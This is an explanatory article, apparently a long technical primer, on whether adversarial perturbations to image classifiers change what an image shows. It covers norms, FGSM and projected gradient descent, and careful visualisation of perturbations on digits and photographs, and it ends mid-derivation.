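# Do adversarial perturbations change what an image shows? Visualising worst-case examples on digits and natural images

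## What it means for a perturbation to change an image's class

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size and computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied such changes most closely in image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "7". The changes are often so slight that people cannot tell the altered picture from the original. When researchers magnify the perturbations and display them as images, some of those for handwritten digits appear to turn one digit into another, while those for photographs usually look like noise. A change in the classifier's answer does not necessarily mean a change in what the picture shows, though the two are easy to confuse.

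### Pixels, losses and norms

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a grey image has one value between 0 and 1, and each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Ordinary image files use 8 bits per value, so the smallest step they can store is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Most work on this subject uses three collections of labelled images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each digit is centred in a greyscale image of 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers (Idiap, *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each with 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The ImageNet version for the annual contest has more than 1.2 million colour photographs in 1,000 classes (Russakovsky,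 Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Its labels come largely from crowd workers, as *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) notes. Classifiers usually take in these photographs at about 224×224 pixels, or some 150,000 numbers.

The loss is a single number that measures how bad a model's output is for a given image and its correct label. It is low when the model assigns the correct label a high probability. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to lower the loss. With the parameters held fixed, the input gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. It has one number for every number in the image, so it can be drawn as a picture. It also shows which changes to the image raise the loss, and most methods of computing perturbations rely on it.

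A method for finding adversarial perturbations needs a limit on their size, called the budget and written ε. Without one, it could replace the image with a different picture. Size is measured with a norm. L0 is the number of changed pixels. L2 is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The worst-case perturbation is the one within the budget that raises the loss most, though in practice researchers can only approximate it.

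Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. Making every pixel of an MNIST digit lighter or darker by 0.25 gives an L∞ size of 0.25, an L0 size of 784 and an L2 size of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Drawing a short stroke by turning 20 pixels from 0 to 1 gives an L0 size of 20 and an L2 size of about 4.5, but an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible. The stroke is the smaller change in L0 and L2 and the larger in L∞, and only the stroke might turn the digit into a different one.

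### The classic finding

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes that are hard to see can make a network misclassify an image. They found such changes for every network they studied and every image they tried. One of their figures shows assorted ImageNet photographs altered in this way, all of which the network classifies as "ostrich".

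A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced the same effect with a single quick calculation from the input gradient. In their best-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after each pixel changes by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. They also tested logistic regression, a very simple model, on telling 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits with an L∞ perturbation of 0.25. The perturbation is visible as grey, but people read the digits without difficulty. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from pairs of images that look identical to people but get different answers from a network.

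These results were about standard models, which are classifiers trained only on unperturbed images. A model is robust if its answer seldom changes under perturbations within some budget. The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which it learns from worst-case perturbed versions of its training images, each with the original's label. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of this on MNIST and cut a network's error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Robustness is relative to a norm and a budget, so a model can be robust to faint changes across the whole image but not to large changes in a few pixels.

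### Three separate questions

When someone shows a perturbed image and says that it "became" another class, they could mean any of three things:

- Did the model's answer change?
- Did the human label change? The human label is the class that people give an image when someone shows it to them.
- Does the perturbation, drawn by itself, resemble anything?

A perturbation can change the model's answer without changing the human label, as in the example of the 3s and 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues also drew that perturbation by itself and remarked that people would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A perturbation can also change the human label without looking like the new class. For example, erasing the left-hand strokes of an 8 can leave a good 3, but the erased part is only a pair of short arcs. And a perturbation may well contain recognisable pieces of another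 class while people still name the original object.

Whether people can see a perturbation does not determine whether it changes an image's class. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish changes that people cannot detect from changes that merely preserve the content. Their example of the latter is a pirated stream of a boxing match, which the pirate may crop or surround with a wide border to get past an automatic filter. Viewers notice the alteration but still see the same match.

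If we ignore how the perturbation looks, there are four cases, because the model's answer and the human label can each change or stay the same. The digits in the right-hand column come from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), in which Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for small changes that alter what people see.

| | Human label unchanged | Human label changed |
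|---|---|---|
| Model's answer unchanged | A digit with mild random noise. Two small networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested made no errors on such digits. | A 3 that people call a 5 after a change to 20 pixels, while the answer of some robust models is still 3. |
| Model's answer changed | A 3 that people still call a 3, while the model's answer is now 7, as in the test by Goodfellow and colleagues. | A digit that people call by a new name after a change to a few pixels, and for which a standard model gives the new name too. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in 80% of the cases where such a change had altered the human label. |

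The lower left cell is the classic adversarial perturbation. The upper right cell is an invariance-based adversarial example, or invariance example for short, which is a perturbed image whose human label has changed while the model's answer has not. The term comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). Tramèr and colleagues added a limit on the size of the perturbation to the definition, because without one, anyone could "perturb" an 8 into an unrelated digit that the model already mistakes for an 8.

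*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of a classifier that can miss a change in an image's class. Suppose the classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Rounding removes most small perturbations, which makes the classifier very robust in L∞. But it also removes a grey stroke just below the threshold, which people can see clearly. A 1 and a 4 that differ only by such a stroke can therefore be identical by the time they reach the rest of the model.

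An image's cell depends on the original image. Suppose people call a perturbed image a 5 and the model classifies it as a 3. It is a classic adversarial example if it began as an ordinary 5 that the model got right, and an invariance example if it began as a 3. In the lower right cell, the model and the people both change their answers, but they may still disagree. The model is then wrong, even though it responded to the change.

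In a fifth case, people cannot name any class. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to some digits that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. It would be odd to call those answers right or wrong about what the images now show. Tramèr and colleagues put images that people cannot label in a "garbage class" and do not count them as invariance examples. The distinction matters when interpreting pictures of perturbations, because making a 3 unreadable is much easier than turning it into a 5.

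### What is the true class of an altered image?

The usual formulation of the problem assumes that a small perturbation leaves an image's class unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues expected a network to be robust because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Adversarial training relies on the same assumption. For an image x with label y, it looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises loss(x + δ, y), keeping y fixed as the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues explicitly described the procedure as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points.

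The assumption that a perturbed image keeps its original class is hard to dispute when the change is imperceptible. With an L∞ budget of 0.25 on digits, or a budget of 20 pixels, it is an empirical claim that could be false.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, showed that the literature had been using three definitions of a successful attack. The first compares the model's answer for the altered image with its answer for the original, the second with the true label of the original, and the third with the true label of the altered image. The definitions agree if the model was right to begin with and small changes never alter the true label. Otherwise they can disagree. If a 3 is altered within the budget until it really is a 5, a model that still answers 3 passes under the first two definitions and fails under the third. A model that changes its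 answer to 5 is correct but fails under the first two, so even a perfect classifier could look fragile under those definitions.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer to compare the classifier's prediction with the true label of the altered image, but that label is usually unavailable. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives this as the reason such errors typically can't be measured, and uses the original image's label instead. Most experiments do something similar, which is fine as long as readers remember that the altered image's label is then an assumption.

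In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) propose a different fix to the definition. They add a reference classifier, which for pictures is human vision, and count a perturbation as adversarial only if the reference classifier's answer stays the same while the model's becomes wrong. This also resolves the puzzle of why several theoretical papers had concluded that no classifier could be both accurate and robust, although people seem to be both. Suggala and colleagues point out that if two nearby images truly belong to different classes, any accurate classifier has to change its answer somewhere on the short path between them, and the older definition treats that change as a weakness.

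If an image's true class is whatever people perceive, then by definition no image can be adversarial for people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, wanted to know whether perturbations could mislead people, so they define an adversarial example as one that causes a mistake, which need not mean a departure from human judgment. What counts as a mistake is clear for some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, because the answer does not depend on what anybody thinks. It is much less clear for an altered photograph, which is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene.

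Defining an image's true class by its history seems as unhelpful as the view that people can never be wrong about the class. If the true class is whatever stood in front of the camera, or whatever digit the writer meant to write, then no perturbation can change it, not even one that paints a dog over the cat.

For practical purposes, Elsayed and colleagues treated the human label of the unaltered image as the truth. They kept the perturbations small and relied on viewers with unlimited time generally still giving that label, so that viewers who saw the image only briefly could be judged mistaken if they disagreed. If a perturbation also changed the unhurried viewers' answers, those answers could no longer serve as the standard. Elsayed and colleagues accept that such a case would need a better source of truth than human labelling.

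The human label is still the workable test, mainly because the alternatives are worse. A norm cannot replace it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) explains that a slight rotation is a large change in norm that people barely notice, while a change that is small in norm can remove an edge that matters. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that avoids this problem is at least as hard as solving the classification task. Under such a distance, every image would lie closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so one could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

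Human labels are also consistent enough to use, at least for digits. When Tramèr and colleagues showed people 100 unaltered MNIST digits, everyone who labelled them agreed on 98, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. A large shift in the labels after a perturbation is therefore unlikely to be chance disagreement.

The test cannot show whether people are right about an altered image or have been fooled by it. Its result also depends on how the experimenter asks. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of people to agree on a label, so a digit that splits opinion evenly between 3 and 5 has no settled label under their rule. Viewing time and the list of permitted answers also matter, since a viewer who must choose between "cat" and "dog" cannot reply "neither". For photographs, some ImageNet classes are too specific, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", which many people could not identify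 even in an untouched picture. Elsayed and colleagues merged such classes into familiar ones like "dog". This makes the human label usable, but the test would then miss a perturbation that turned one breed into another.

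## Computing a worst-case perturbation and showing it to scale

The worst-case perturbation of an image x with label y is the δ within the budget ε that maximises loss(x + δ, y). In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) compare finding it with ordinary training, which adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attack instead adjusts the image to raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed.

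In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that checking every perturbation within the usual budgets is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Every picture of a "worst-case" perturbation of a deep network therefore shows an approximation, and the choice of approximation affects how the picture looks.

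### A formula for any norm

Over a short distance, the loss behaves like a straight slope. If g is the input gradient at x, and an image has n numbers, then

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

We now want to make the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ as large as possible without exceeding the budget. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem for the family of Lp norms. The Lp norm of δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p). It is the ordinary length when p = 2 and the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1, and the L∞ norm is its limit as p grows.

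Their derivation takes a few lines. Making δ longer in the same direction always increases the sum, so the best δ uses the entire budget. At the best δ, it must also be impossible to gain by taking a little of the budget from one pixel and giving it to another. This happens when, for every pixel, the gain from a small extra change is in the same proportion to its cost. The gain is |gᵢ|, and the cost in the Lp norm is proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1). So |δᵢ| has to be proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), and δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ. Scaling the result to size ε gives

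δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ) × (|gᵢ| / G)^(1/(p−1))

where G is the size of the gradient in the Lq norm, with q chosen so that 1/p + 1/q = 1. The loss then rises by about ε × G. A standard result, Hölder's inequality, guarantees that nothing within the budget raises the straight-line approximation further.

The exponent 1/(p−1) determines how the perturbation looks, because it controls how much the strong parts of the gradient stand out from the weak ones.

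When **p = ∞**, the exponent is 0, so every ratio becomes 1 and each pixel changes by exactly ε, up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method and used it to make a network label a panda "gibbon". A pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as the one that affects it most. The perturbation has only two values, except at pixels where the gradient is exactly zero, so it tends to look like dense speckle even if the gradient is concentrated on the object.

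For **p = 2**, the exponent is 1, and the perturbation is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this "Fast Gradient L2". The picture of the perturbation has shades, with influential pixels strong and the rest faint. Lyu and colleagues used this version for the digits in which they saw one numeral begin to turn into another.

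As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, every ratio below 1 shrinks to zero, and the whole budget goes to the pixel whose gradient is largest in absolute value. The perturbation then appears as a single dot. (The formula for this case in Lyu and colleagues omits the sign and the absolute value, which the general formula supplies.) A pixel on the 0–1 scale can change by at most 1, so any budget beyond that goes to the next most influential pixel, and so on.

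L0, the number of changed pixels, is outside this family and needs a search. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, first let every pixel change and find a small L2 perturbation that works. They then freeze the pixel that contributes least and repeat until the attack fails. On a standard MNIST model, this leaves an average of 8.5 changed pixels for the easiest wrong class and 33 for the hardest. These L0 changes are visible, unlike most of their L2 changes.

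Scaling the gradient until its largest entry equals ε also keeps the perturbation within an L∞ budget, without using the sign. The survey lists this as "Fast Gradient L∞". It raises the loss less than the sign version, but it keeps the shading of the gradient. Two pictures captioned "L∞, ε = 8/255" can therefore look quite different if one shows signs and the other a scaled gradient.

### A linear classifier by hand

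A linear classifier makes the formula easy to check because its slope never changes. It computes a score by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results to a constant. In this example, a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The classifier has weights 4, −2, 2 and 1 and a constant of −1.6, and the image has four pixels, all 0.5. The score is 2 − 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 1.6 = 0.9, so the answer is A.

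An attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.9 to get the answer B. Under an L∞ budget, each pixel can move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best attack lowers every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The four pixels then lower the score by 4ε, 2ε, 2ε and ε, or 9ε in all. For any linear classifier, the best attack moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 9 here. A budget of ε = 0.1 brings the score to 0, and any larger budget changes the answer.

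With an L2 limit of ε, the worst-case perturbation moves the score by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. With an L1 limit of ε, it moves the score by ε times the largest absolute weight, which is 4.

| Norm | Changes to the four pixels | Size needed to reach a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.9 / 9 = 0.1 |
| L2 | −0.144, +0.072, −0.072, −0.036 | 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 |
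| L1 | −0.225, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 |

All three perturbations lower the score by exactly 0.9, but they would look very different as pictures. The L∞ picture would not show that the first pixel matters four times as much as the last, and the L1 picture would leave out the last three pixels.

Suppose instead that the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to move each pixel up or down by 0.1. Only one of the 16 possible patterns brings the score to 0. With hundreds of pixels, the gap between the worst pattern and a typical random one is far larger, because the worst pattern's many tiny changes add up.

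Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on 3s and 7s works in the same way. Its loss rises whenever the score moves towards the wrong class, so the sign of the weights gives the exact worst case under L∞. Every 3 gets the same perturbation, and every 7 gets its negative. A picture of the perturbation therefore shows the model's weights and nothing about the particular digit. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image as well as the weights.

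### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the slope varies as the image changes, so a single step can miss the worst case. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version usually lie on different pieces, and that there are considerably more bends in that direction than in a random one. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its perturbed version and found that the target class's score rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two findings are compatible, because a score curve with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. Together they would explain why one step often fools a standard model without finding the worst-case perturbation.

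The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack for adversarial training. (The loss goes up, but the method is ordinary gradient descent on the negative of the loss.) For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

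1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image, still using the original label.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the budget: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is a valid image.
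6. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.
7. If time allows, run the whole procedure again from other random starts and keep the result with the highest loss.

For an L2 budget, step 3 moves a distance α along the gradient, and step 4 scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that. Under L∞ with ε = 0.3, projection keeps a pixel that started at 0.1 between −0.2 and 0.4, and clipping narrows this range to between 0 and 0.4.

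Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and ε = 8 with 7 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10 (on the 0–255 scale). The steps add up to 0.4 and 14, enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget but not from one edge to the other. The method has changed little since then. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their CIFAR-10 models with the same budget and step size, a random start and 10 steps.

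The extra steps matter most on robust models. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network classified 95.6% of digits correctly after a single fast-gradient-sign step. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% with 40 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 56.1% with one step to 45.8% with 20 steps.

Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses for a given image were close together, with no outliers, which suggests that a few restarts are usually enough to find nearly the highest loss that gradients can find. But the perturbations were about as far apart as two random points within the budget would be, and nearly at right angles to each other. So an image has a great many worst-case perturbations of similar strength, and someone who draws only one cannot tell which of its details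 another run would reproduce. Drawing the results of several random starts side by side shows which details recur, with little extra work.

They also found that as the budget grows, the perturbations resemble the input gradient at the original image less, and some pointed partly against it. A picture of the gradient is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a small worst-case perturbation but not a large one.

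Stronger evaluations combine several methods. The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, one looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and one uses no gradients. AutoAttack is good for measuring accuracy but less suited to producing pictures, because neighbouring images in a gallery may come from different methods.

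Gradients can also fail for numerical reasons. Carlini and Wagner examined a defence called defensive distillation, which made a network's internal scores roughly 100 times larger. This pushed the network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, and several attacks failed. An attack that used the internal scores instead of the probabilities succeeded every time. A blank or nearly blank gradient picture may therefore result from rounding, and is not evidence that the model is robust.

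### Choosing a target and a stopping point

The attacks described so far are untargeted. They raise the loss for the correct label y, and any wrong prediction counts as a success. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label t. To make the fast gradient sign method targeted, we replace y with t in the gradient and subtract the step rather than adding it.

Making a model predict a particular wrong class is harder than causing just any error. Carlini and Wagner picked target classes at random and ran the fast gradient sign method with whatever perturbation size worked best. It reached the target class for 42% of MNIST digits, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and only 2% of ImageNet photographs. A version that takes many small steps reached it for at least 99% of images in all three datasets.

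A targeted attack makes it easier to judge whether a perturbation shows anything, because the researcher can choose a definite question, such as "Does this 3 now look more like an 8?", before looking at the picture. With an untargeted attack, the researcher learns the model's new answer only afterwards, and it is tempting to search the picture for signs of that answer.

The other choice is whether to use a fixed budget or look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. An attack with a fixed budget uses all of it, even if a tenth would have changed the model's answer. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues formulated the search for the smallest perturbation as minimising the L2 length of δ, subject to the model giving the target label and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target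 label, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful perturbation.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, is a simpler method, which Chan (2020) derives for two classes in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves straight to where the approximate score is 0, and repeats until the network's actual answer changes. On a linear classifier one step is enough, and its length would be the 0.18 in the L2 row of the table above.

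Carlini and Wagner obtained smaller perturbations by replacing the attack's usual loss with the gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of the target class. The attack stopped reducing that gap once it closed. They tried seven formulas, and the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. On standard models, their perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10 for the easiest wrong class, and 0.32 on ImageNet for an untargeted attack. Their ImageNet model took in images of 299×299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers, and changing only 6,700 of those numbers by one 8-bit step each would give a perturbation of the same length.

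The smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer takes the image only to the boundary between two classes, so the result should not be expected to look fully like the new class. The size of this perturbation also varies from image to image. A fixed budget gives perturbations of similar size and pushes the image well past the boundary, so the changes are easier to see. Both approaches are valid, but comparing a picture from one with a picture from the other can make a dataset or model seem more "meaningful" only because its perturbations are larger.

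### Drawing the perturbation

The visualisation needs both the perturbed image, x + δ, and the difference image, δ. The model receives the perturbed image, which is also the one people should label. The difference image shows where the change lies. It is usually too faint to see without magnification, and half of its values may be negative, which an ordinary image cannot represent.

To display the perturbations in their ImageNet examples, Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the difference by 10 on the 0–255 scale, added 128 so that "no change" appeared as mid-grey, and clipped values outside the range to 0 or 255. With a budget of 8/255, this puts every value between 48 and 208. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is 76.5 steps, which gives 128 ± 765, so every pixel changed by the full budget becomes pure black or pure white. The largest magnification that avoids clipping is 0.5/ε, or about 1.7 for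 the MNIST budget, 16 for 8/255 and 32 for 4/255. Clipping does little harm to a picture with only two values, but in a picture of a scaled gradient it erases the difference between strong and very strong pixels.

Plotting software often rescales an image automatically so that its values fill the range from black to white. A perturbation of length 0.01 and one of length 10 then look equally bold. The remedy is to set the display limits by hand, use the same limits for all the pictures in a comparison, and print the magnification factor beside them.

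A plot of the perturbation should show the sign of each change. In another figure, Szegedy and colleagues drew the absolute value of the difference, which makes brightened and darkened pixels look the same. For digits, this would hide whether ink was added or erased, and an 8 turns into a 3 only by erasing. A signed colour map shows the difference by using white for no change, red for an increase and blue for a decrease, with both colours reaching full strength at the same magnitude. Colour photographs need one such map for each of the red, green and blue channels, or a magnified difference image centred on mid-grey.

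Magnifying a difference image only changes the display, but adding a magnified perturbation back to the image creates a new image far outside the original budget. Lyu and colleagues did this to their digits, increasing the perturbation's L2 length from 1 to 10. The result can be informative, but it no longer shows the perturbation that fooled the model, and the model may classify the new image differently. Chan points out that continuing past the boundary in the same direction can lead into a third class or back into the original one. Anyone who shows a magnified image should therefore run the model on it too.

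Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 makes the actual change smaller than the computed δ. This has a large effect on digits because most of their pixels are exactly 0 and many of the others are close to 1, so the changes that survive are mainly increases on the background and decreases on the ink. If increases are drawn in red and decreases in blue, a picture of the clipped change shows the original digit in blue on a red background, even if the perturbation was pure noise. Someone who saw this picture only for an adversarial perturbation could easily mistake the digit's outline for something the model had learned.

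Carlini and Wagner point out that if an attack clips pixels inside the function it is minimising, a pixel that has gone far past the limit has a gradient of zero, so the attack never moves it back into range. They avoid this by rewriting each pixel as a smooth function whose values always stay in range. They also round the result to whole 8-bit steps and adjust it if rounding makes the attack fail. Rounding has little effect on a change of 0.1 per pixel, but a change of less than half a step (about 0.002) is lost when the file is saved.

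**A random perturbation as a control.** The simplest safeguard against seeing patterns in noise is to also draw a random perturbation of the same size. For an L∞ picture, the control moves each pixel by +ε or −ε at random. For an L2 picture, it is random noise scaled to the same L2 norm. Shuffling the pixels of the worst-case perturbation also works, and keeps its size exactly the same in every norm. The control should go through the same clipping, magnification and colour map, so that any effects of these steps, such as an outline of the digit, appear in both pictures.

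The model should also be tested on the random-noise control. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial perturbations with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel that made two small MNIST networks wrong every time. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as strong, produced error rates of only 5% and 4.3%, so the networks' errors clearly depended on the direction of the change. The control also helps with the separate question of whether that direction means anything to people. If viewers find as many 8s in the noise as in the perturbation, the 8s are not evidence that it does.

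### Comparing the budget with the image

Papers report the size of a perturbation in several ways, which makes their pictures hard to compare. Szegedy and colleagues give the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared change per pixel. Carlini and Wagner give the L2 length, and Mądry and colleagues the L∞ size. The root mean square is the L2 length divided by √n, where n is the number of values in the image. For an MNIST digit √n is 28, so an L2 length of 1 is a root mean square of 0.036, and a length of 10 is 0.36. Szegedy and colleagues report distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 for their two small networks, which convert to L2 lengths of 1.6 and 1.8. These are close to the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner found for a different network and a random target.

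When each of an image's n pixels changes by exactly ε, the root mean square change is also ε, and the L2 length is ε × √n, the greatest that an L∞ budget of ε allows. For the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 on 28 × 28 pixels, this length is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4.

The usual budget allows a perturbation of length 8.4, which is nearly as long as a typical digit. The length of an image is its L2 distance from a completely black one. We can estimate it for a typical digit from the pixel mean of 0.1307 and standard deviation of 0.3081 that programmers routinely use to normalise MNIST. The average squared pixel value is the mean squared plus the standard deviation squared, or 0.0171 + 0.0949 = 0.112. Multiplying by 784 pixels gives 87.8, and the square root is about 9.4.

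The table shows the same calculation for photographs, using each dataset's usual normalisation constants. The budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are from RobustBench.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (224×224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image, n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Change per value at L2 length 1 (root mean square) | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Change per value at L2 length 10 (root mean square) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.026 |
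| Usual L∞ budget | 0.3 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |
| Greatest L2 length within that budget | 8.4 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Length of a typical image | 9.4 | 30 | 195 |
| Budget as a share of that length | 90% | 6% | 3% |
| Length after subtracting the average colour | 8.6 | 14 | 88 |
| Budget as a share of that length | 97% | 13% | 7% |

The last two rows subtract the dataset's average colour before measuring an image's length. Much of a photograph's distance from black is plain brightness, which carries little information about what the picture shows, and the subtraction removes most of it. The budgets for photographs then look about twice as large relative to the image, but they are still a small fraction of it, while the digit budget is almost as large as the digit image itself.

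This difference alone could explain part of the contrast between digits and photographs. A perturbation with nearly the same L2 norm as the digit is large enough to draw and erase strokes, but one with 3% of a photograph's norm is too small to draw a dog, whatever the model has learned. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to use budgets of similar size relative to the images, or at least report how much they differ. Lyu and colleagues moved in this direction by raising their L2 budget from 1 for digits to about 2 for CIFAR-10. That keeps the change per value the same, although the photographs have three times the norm of the digits.

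The norm limits the shape of a perturbation as well as its size. An L∞ budget of 0.3 can lift the black background to 0.3 and lower white ink to 0.7, which leaves the digit faded but legible, but it cannot erase a white stroke. Mądry and colleagues note that a budget above 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey and so defeat any classifier. An L2 budget has no limit per pixel, so the perturbation can be concentrated in a few pixels. A length of 4.5, about half that of a digit, is enough for the 20-pixel stroke described earlier, and Mądry and colleagues remark that perturbations of that length could confuse even people. Clipping also shortens the L∞ perturbation, from 8.4 to 5.9 if it cancels half of the changes.

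A small share also doesn't guarantee that a photograph still shows the same thing. In a small study with people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their labels after an attack with the 8/255 budget on a robust model. Standard budgets for the same dataset can also differ greatly. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses both an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the L∞ budget allows perturbations more than three times as long in L2 norm.

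All these figures assume pixel values between 0 and 1. On the 0–255 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is 8. Many programs normalise images before the model receives them, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and a budget applied after that step corresponds to a different change in brightness. On normalised MNIST digits, for example, ε = 0.3 changes the actual brightness by only 0.3 × 0.3081 ≈ 0.09. Similarly, the panda's published ε of 0.007 is larger than 1/255 because Goodfellow and colleagues measured it after their network had converted the image to its own scale.

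## Reading perturbations of handwritten digits

In 2015, Lyu and colleagues published pictures in which perturbations appear to turn some handwritten digits into others. They randomly picked MNIST images of the digits 0 to 9 and perturbed them to raise the loss of a sigmoid network, a neural network whose internal units give outputs that vary smoothly from 0 to 1. Each perturbation was the input gradient scaled to a chosen L2 length.

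At a length of 1, the perturbed digits look the same as the originals at first glance. Lyu and colleagues then drew the perturbations alone, magnified ten times, but admitted that these were still hard to make sense of by eye. Recognisable changes appeared only in digits drawn with perturbations of length 10. The 2 lost its bottom right corner and became a 7, the 3 became an 8, and the 6 lost one part and gained another to become a 5. The 0, 1 and 9 stayed clear, while the 4, 5, 7 and 8 became fuzzy.

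A patch that removes the corner of a 2 suggests a 7 only when seen on top of the 2, so the difference image can look meaningless even when the perturbed image shows an obvious change.

### How a gradient could erase one digit and draw another

Lyu and colleagues explain the pictures by splitting the gradient into parts. The network's last step computes one score for each of the ten digits and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Let p₇ be the probability of a 7, and let t₇ be 1 if the image really is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. Let J₇ record how fast the score for 7 rises as each pixel gets lighter. J₇ has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture, and the ten such pictures together make up the Jacobian. For the usual loss, the input gradient is

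g = (p₀ − t₀)J₀ + (p₁ − t₁)J₁ + … + (p₉ − t₉)J₉

Each bracket is the prediction error for one digit. The error is negative for the correct digit and positive for the others, and the ten errors add up to zero.

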